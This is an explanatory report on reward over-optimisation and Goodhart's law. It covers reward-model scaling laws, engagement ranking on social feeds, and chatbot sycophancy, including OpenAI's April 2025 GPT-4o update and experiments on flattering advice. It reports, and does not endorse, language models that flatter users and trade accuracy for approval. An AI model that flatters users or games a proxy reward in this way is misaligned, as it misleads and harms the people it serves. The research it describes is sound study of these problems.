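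The simplest method was best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. To measure how far the selected answers differ from the language model's usual ones, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

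KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 when n is 1, about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold model's score, which plays the part of the true reward, follows this curve:

true reward = d(a − bd)

The number a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends downwards. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, while the small model's score keeps rising.

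These values of a and b keep the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for best-of-n, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. The researchers stopped at 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2, and saw true reward decline within that range. They had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, so the larger run tested it on results they had not yet seen.

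For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b log d), and both the rise and the fall happened over much larger divergences. Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, as many developers do to keep a language model close to its starting point. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at any given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

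They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. This suggests retraining the reward model on fresh answers along the way. They calculate that covering the same distance with k successive reward models would add bd log k to the true reward, if a and b stay the same each time. This gives some support for updating the reward as the system changes, but they did not test it in these experiments.

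The experiments measured the gap between the small reward models and the gold reward model, which is still only a model of people's recorded judgements. They did not measure the gap between those judgements and what people want. If the people comparing answers prefer flattering ones, the gold model also leaves out part of what people want.

Some developers train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation curves with this method, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well.

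Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If developers raise K faster than log M, they risk over-optimising, and data helps only slowly. By the formula alone, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the limit by about 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, but for the smallest reward models a curve in log M, without the square root, fitted about equally well. They have not yet tested it with human judges or by actually retraining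 a language model.

Other work suggests that the fall is not inevitable. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies problems with checkable answers and treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. As the number of samples grows, accuracy may keep improving or wrong answers may start to win, depending on how the reward model's scores are distributed. The paper derives a way to use the reward scores alone to estimate the risk of taking too many samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall and proposes a more pessimistic selection rule that does not require retraining the reward model.

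### When people adopt the number as their goal

People may no longer know what they want or be able to notice its loss. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term surrogation for managers' tendency to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may come to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

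Bonuses make surrogation worse, but Choi and his colleagues found that it persisted when they removed the incentive. Later research found it in managers who had only been shown a measure. According to Tayler and Michael Harris, Wells Fargo's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, which it measured by cross-selling, or how many products each customer bought. Management let the measure replace the strategy, and a huge fraud involving customers' accounts followed.

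The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related process he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Value capture changes what people care about, whereas surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents. For example, a learner might take up chemistry out of curiosity and start using an app that counts consecutive days of practice. A year later she chooses whatever short lesson will keep the count going and no longer misses the hard ones.

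This makes updating the reward a weaker remedy, because somebody first has to notice that an omitted good has declined. If the company asks this learner whether she is satisfied, she may truthfully say yes, but her answer would be poor evidence that the app serves the interest that brought her to it.

A simple target can be useful when people choose it for a reason and can drop it when it stops helping. For example, someone who can't get started on chemistry may decide to count days because a vague wish to learn has never got her to open the book. Research on surrogation gives this some support. Managers who had helped to select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measure, though merely taking part in the discussion did not seem to have the same effect. Paying managers on several measures instead of one also reduced this confusion.

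### Objections to the argument

Pushing on one measure often helps the others, because many good outcomes rise together. Learners who master algebra, for example, tend to be happier with the app, renew their subscriptions and recommend their teachers. This explains why the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve slopes upwards. Whether the benefit continues under strong optimisation depends partly on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the measure's error.

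Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but some people are thousands of times richer than average, so statisticians say that wealth has a heavier tail than height. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus an error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores mostly reflect real merit and optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution, but a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores when extreme errors are common enough. Ordinary data contain few extreme cases, so a strong correlation in past records is little help in working out which kind of error a company is dealing with.

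A second objection is that developers can simply stop in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. It establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, but it also shows that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. That amount is hard to find. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model. A company doesn't have one, so it has to keep collecting evidence about the real goal, such as exam results, while the number it is raising still looks good.

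Stopping early also doesn't settle a disagreement between stakeholders, because even if they all agree that over-optimisation is bad, they may want to stop at different points. Suppose further training on some reward changes learners' well-being by d(1 − 0.1d) and teachers' by d(1 − 0.2d), where d is how far the training has gone. Learners do best at d = 5 and teachers at d = 2.5. If the company stops at the learners' peak, teachers gain nothing. If it stops at the teachers' peak, learners gain about 1.9 of a possible 2.5.

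Finally, a vague goal can be as bad for people as a narrow measure. If the company tells its staff only to "help learners", the staff can call almost anything help, and learners will find it hard to complain without numbers to point to. Discretion can also be biased, and Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with the health program's risk scores by comparing numbers.

This is a good reason to measure things, but not to reward a single measure heavily. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company can know the exam scores and still pay a fixed wage. The tutoring company could track exam results, teachers' hours and complaints, and investigate if any of them gets worse, without training the app to maximise them. The company would give up some of the gains from optimisation, and its managers might still mistake the numbers for the goal.

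## Engagement and what users want: evidence from social feeds

The tutoring company can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether its app serves learners, and these may conflict. Engagement, such as minutes of practice, shows what learners do. Stated preferences are what they say they want. Lasting benefit is how much better off the app leaves them. A learner might spend an hour on easy quizzes, say afterwards that she would have preferred a proper lesson, and then find in the June exam that she remembers only the quizzes.

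Social media companies mostly rely on engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023. For each tweet, its software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. This approach treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, which economists call revealed preference. Economists often trust behaviour more than surveys, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may be affected by what they think the questioner wants to hear. Data on behaviour is also plentiful, whereas few users answer surveys or press a "show less" button.

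But many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. In experiments where researchers persuaded people to stop using social media, the participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

### Crisps, salad and the length of a session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. They assume that the platform, like the host, wants only to benefit its users but can observe only what they do.

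In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The user looks at posts or videos one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability of 1 − q that the considered self has had enough, and from then on further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else. If that time is worth 1 per item, and an item is worth v on average while the considered self still wants more, then:

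average items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the user wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number she sees after she has had enough. The second term lengthens the session but reduces the benefit. The following table uses invented values, with v = 1.5.

| Feed | p | Items wanted | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
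| Original | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14. An A/B test that measured only session length would rate them equally, although one reduces the benefit by three quarters and the other increases it.

Suppose the company makes the feed even more tempting and p reaches 0.9. A session would now last 19 items on average and leave the user worse off by 4. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app and foresees this loss, so the user stops coming. As the feed becomes more tempting, engagement therefore rises steadily and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

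The model also suggests that the effect of features such as autoplay depends on the content. Autoplay is harmful if the videos are like crisps but may be a convenience if they are like salad. The researchers propose that companies combine engagement data with a small amount of other evidence to find out which kind of content they are serving. Return visits may be more informative than session length because, in the model, the considered self controls them. This fits Bing's decision to judge its search engine by sessions per user. But people also open apps out of habit, which the model rules out.

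The considered self may not always be right. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. This is reasonable for someone who wants to stop eating crisps, but someone who feels she ought to read more foreign news may be right to prefer football clips.

### How Facebook and YouTube changed their measures

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty. Comments were meant to indicate conversation, but angry arguments also produce many of them. Staff found that the change rewarded outrage and that some publishers and political parties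 had adapted their posts accordingly.

The Washington Post reported that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The new measure's effect depended on the weight given to each type of interaction, even though the measure had seemed much closer to what users valued than time or clicks did.

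YouTube first based its recommendations on clicks and views, which encouraged misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, since people tend to leave a video that doesn't deliver what its title promised. But people can also watch a video to the end and regret it. YouTube later asked a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time", and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers it hadn't asked.

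Other companies have made similar changes. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms now use predictions of users' survey answers in ranking, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. But surveys still play a small part, and engagement remains the main basis for ranking.

### What insiders told the BBC

In March 2026, the BBC published testimony from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders about how companies had made such choices. Matt Motyl, a researcher at Facebook (later Meta) from 2019 to 2023, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. According to one study, people respond strongly to posts that outrage them, and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Facebook's own staff had recognised that its algorithms were making the same mistake as the host with the crisps.

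The same research included a warning that Facebook could choose to "keep feeding users fast-food", but that this would eventually stop working. Mint, summarising the BBC's report, wrote that Facebook had chosen to do so, though in the quoted study this was only an option.

Several of the insiders described pressure to compete with TikTok. A former Meta engineer said his team had worked to reduce harmful but legal "borderline" content until a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting it where users were engaging with it. He said management told staff this was because the share price was down. Another former employee said Meta assigned 700 people to expand Reels, Instagram's short-video service, while safety teams could not get two specialists in child protection or ten in election integrity. According to Motyl, safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce a protective feature,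 and those teams had reason to refuse because toxic material gets more engagement.

Internal research found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than on Instagram's main feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent. These figures do not show how much of the difference was due to ranking, since the two services may have attracted different posts and viewers.

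Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, said that engineers paid little attention to what posts contained and relied on safety teams to remove harmful ones. He compared this to a car, where one team builds the engine and expects another to handle the brakes. A current member of TikTok's safety staff said that managers had told his team to handle some complaints involving politicians before reports of harm to teenagers. He attributed this to the company's wish to avoid regulation or bans.

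Both companies reject the accusations. Meta said, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," and pointed to its investment in safety and its protections for teenagers. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that dedicated teams handle child safety cases separately, so the order in which one team handles complaints does not delay them.

Executives also dispute that harmful material is profitable. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a Meta policy director told British MPs on 24 March that misinformation is not good for business, because users don't want to see it and advertisers don't want to appear beside it. TikTok's representative made a similar argument about advertisers. They were answering a question about misinformation, a narrower category than borderline content. Even if their argument is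 correct for the company over several years, it may have little influence on a team that has to raise revenue by the next quarter.

The insiders' testimony is better evidence of how people inside the companies saw their incentives than of what the feeds did to users. Some of the witnesses were anonymous, and people who give interviews for a documentary about harm are unlikely to be typical employees. Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure the feeds directly.

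### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of ranking from those of users' own choices. A feed may be full of angry posts because the user follows angry people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

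The main results in the 2023 preprint of the same paper are in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies, in this case among the tweets in the chronological list.

| Outcome | Ranked list compared with chronological list |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
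| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Along with its bad effects on mood, ranking by engagement made readers slightly happier, and they liked the ranked tweets a little more overall. The clearest conflict between behaviour and stated preference was over politics, where the ranking selected much angrier tweets and users said they wanted those tweets less.

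The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge the emotion and hostility in the tweets, in case readers had misread them, and the results were similar. An independent study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and made a new list of the ten that the person most wanted to see. This list contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and readers felt happier.

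However, nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the list contained fewer tweets from political opponents. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. The new list also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, so asking people to reflect will not remove it. In earlier research on Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

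The side effect may depend on the method. Many tweets received the same rating, and the researchers broke these ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the new list contained much less hostility without showing people more of their own side. A real platform could also choose from far more than twenty tweets, including civil ones from opponents that few people in the study had a chance to rate.

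The study captured a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds may understate the long-term effect of ranking, because ranking also changes the chronological feed as people follow accounts they discover in the ranked one and writers learn what attracts attention. On the other hand, people who feel worse about opponents just after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long.

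### When a reply is an objection

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, later looked for the source of the conflict in the kinds of engagement that X counts. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked each about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to judge which values appeared in posts from the accounts each person followed, then examined which of these posts X's ranking was more likely to show.

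A rank correlation measured how closely the results matched each person's values. It is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's own values reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.30, while the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

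Users' behaviour may explain this. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user argues with a post, the feed may therefore show her more posts like it, and she may reply to those too.

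Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation by changing the weights, and the data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, though, X could reduce the mismatch without surveys by giving replies less weight, as Facebook did with angry reactions. The evidence may also be out of date. X's representative told the British MPs in March 2026 that the company had overhauled its recommendation algorithm over the previous year, after both studies collected their data.

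### Five other rankings, tested for six months

An audit can show what a ranking selects, but not what would happen if people used a different one for months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this without the platforms' cooperation. Their browser extension intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit or X before the participant saw them, sent the text to the researchers' server and displayed an altered feed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that any delay would be the same for everyone.

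The researchers chose three of the five rankers through a peer-reviewed competition and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the American presidential election.

| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Down, not statistically significant |
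| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that did not fit stereotypes of either party | Down, not statistically significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Down, not statistically significant |
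| Add News | Added news on topics similar to those in the user's feed, from 95 reliable and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. The researchers measured it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 and say how comfortable they would be with friends from each. They had announced in advance that they would combine the five rankers and compare them with the control group.

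| Outcome | Combined effect of the rankers |
|---|---|
| Polarisation index | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between the ratings of the two parties | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for political violence | No significant effect |

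Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the change is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of that rise. The effect is still small. Someone who rated her own party 50 points above the other would now rate it 48.5 points above.

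There is also some risk that the result is due to chance. The study had ten primary outcomes, and the fall in polarisation passed only the usual 5% significance threshold. With ten independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. But the estimates for all five rankers pointed in the same direction, and similar experiments have found effects of similar size.

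Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the final sample. Only 3,739 responded to the last survey, although people left the treatment and control groups at similar rates. By that survey, in January, participants had been using the altered feeds for about three to four and a half months, which is still much longer than most experiments of this kind last.

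*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own announcement, argues that a platform would get bigger effects by adopting such a ranking itself, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their browsing. It adds that less polarised users also share less polarising material, and that journalists and politicians might change what they write if a different sort of post did well. These reasons are plausible, but writers could also learn to imitate whatever the software counts as constructive. The researchers had a small warning of this problem when they found that a component meant to detect nuance mostly detected comment length, and they removed that component.

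### Did engagement really hold up?

According to the paper's subtitle, the rankers reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. It looks roughly constant only when the increase on X is averaged with the losses on Facebook and Reddit. The extra time spent on X would not offset the loss for Meta, which owns Facebook but not X.

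The losses were small, about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and the gain on X was about 19 seconds. But companies that run feeds for billions of people pay attention to small changes, and an executive responsible for next quarter's revenue may care about a loss of 22 seconds. The extension couldn't record time on phones, so the effect on people's total use is unknown.

Nobody knows why X was different. Stafford speculates that X had filled its feed with so much infuriating material that users found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. In the crisps model, X would have been close to the point where further temptation drives people away. But Diverse Approval, which also aimed to show posts that both parties would value, significantly reduced time on X, so if Stafford is right, only some of the alternative rankings provided that relief.

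The experiment supports the claim that reducing polarisation does not always reduce engagement, which is weaker than the claim in the subtitle. Stray and colleagues similarly write that one cannot assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier, where society can gain more only if the company loses something.

### Removing a ranking or replacing it

Stray and colleagues review other experiments that make the results easier to interpret. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) also used a browser extension, but only on X and for ten days. They moved polarising posts further down the feed, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 in the longer study. The difference could easily be due to the method, the period or chance. Together the studies suggest that changing which political posts people see can slightly change how they feel about opponents, and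 that the effect isn't limited to the first few days.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched people on X between the ranked feed and a chronological one. They found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, but no change in affective polarisation. Earlier experiments, run with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 election, also found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, disabling reshares or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources.

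These results are compatible. A chronological feed removes one way of choosing posts without replacing it with a better one, and accounts that constantly post insults can still fill the feed. The rankers that worked best either added something new or moved hostile posts down and constructive ones up. The audit of Twitter found more hostility in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but that difference may be too small or too brief to change how people feel about a party they have disliked for years.

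### A better feed for whom?

Users reported a slightly worse experience with the altered feeds. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News (−0.068 standard deviations) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and that some rankers may have removed posts users valued. They also note that they had no real chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first.

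Add News therefore had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the worst effect on users' experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by nearly as much without a significant decline in experience, so the trade-off was avoidable. But a company that had only Add News would have to decide whether to make its feed a little less pleasant for a benefit that would go partly to people who never open it.

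Asking users what they want would not settle that decision. In Milli and colleagues' study, ranking by stated preference showed people fewer posts from their political opponents, while several rankers in the later experiment were designed to show people views they might not have chosen. A user who says she doesn't want such posts may be sincere and well informed about her own interests. Her neighbours may still prefer that she see some of them, because how she votes and treats people who disagree with her affects them.

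## User approval as the reward: evidence from chatbots

The research on social feeds suggests that companies should ask people what they want as well as watch what they do. Chatbot developers already ask their users for feedback. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lets users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and also records which of two answers they prefer. If developers put these ratings into the reward, they train the chatbot to win users' approval.

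Approval here means a favourable reaction to an answer at the time or soon afterwards. Suppose a learner shows the tutoring app's chatbot a proof with a mistake in it, and the chatbot calls the proof excellent. She gives the answer a thumbs-up, so it has her approval, but it isn't accurate. It also brings her no benefit, since she learns nothing. If she makes the same mistake in the June exam, she may wish the chatbot had told her, and the answer would then lack her later endorsement. The four measures can also disagree in other ways. A blunt correction may be accurate but harmful if it makes her give up, and she may later be grateful for undeserved praise that kept her going.

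Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge their answers instead of improving the answers. Ratings do little to prevent this because they don't record why people gave them. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) note in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that people may prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or shorter. When developers combine these reasons into one score, training may reward answers that are reassuring but false.

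### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, gives a much fuller account.

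OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. In choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

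An invented example shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering answer 5, while users rate them 4 and 9. With a 30% weight on user ratings, the frank answer scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not said what the real weights were.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and got generally good results. It then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, but none of the tests it required before a launch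 measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched because users had responded well.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of data as the new reward. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, those ratings train the model to flatter and also make the flattering model look better in the test. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, though nobody had quantified them.

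By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to invite volunteers to try some models early, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which is still a form of approval but allows more time for the results of bad advice to appear.

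### How usage outweighed the doubts

For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told them that when OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used the chatbot, some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

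Engineers had produced many candidate versions of the April update and tested a handful of the best on users. Staff called the most successful one HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described a weaker warning, in which testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users.

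After the launch, OpenAI's most vocal users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Oddly, users had preferred HH in the test but then objected to it. Those who complained may have been a minority with different tastes. But a person can also enjoy each compliment, then notice that the chatbot compliments everything and realise that the praise means little. Ratings of single answers would miss this change of mind. User feedback therefore contributed to the mistake, but it also helped OpenAI discover it, because the complaints were about the chatbot's general behaviour.

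The rollback restored ChatGPT's March version, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases show that the harm can be much worse than undeserved praise, but not how often sycophancy causes such a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

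### Experiments with flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. To measure how common flattery was, the researchers first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, 11 leading models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

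They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an answer that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the flattering answers with the critical ones in the first and third experiments.

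| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received critical answers, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. A company that used user ratings to choose between the two chatbots would pick the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

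The size of the effect depends heavily on what flattery is compared with. According to the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one GPT-4o chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite of all three. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them surer. The researchers had considered a neutral chatbot but found that people often took neutral answers as support.

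It is also unclear how much of the change in the third experiment was harmful. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and they heard only one side. Some participants probably had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that told them otherwise gave them bad advice. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, at least for anyone who accepts the forum's verdict, but participants had no real relationship to lose in them.

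### Compared with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. They made it by having the model remove any supportive language from its answers in a second pass. In the longest of their five studies, they divided 1,364 Americans into four groups, which had a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks.

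People who used the sycophantic chatbot came to feel nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though this measure was exploratory. They did not spend less time with others or become significantly less humble about their opinions.

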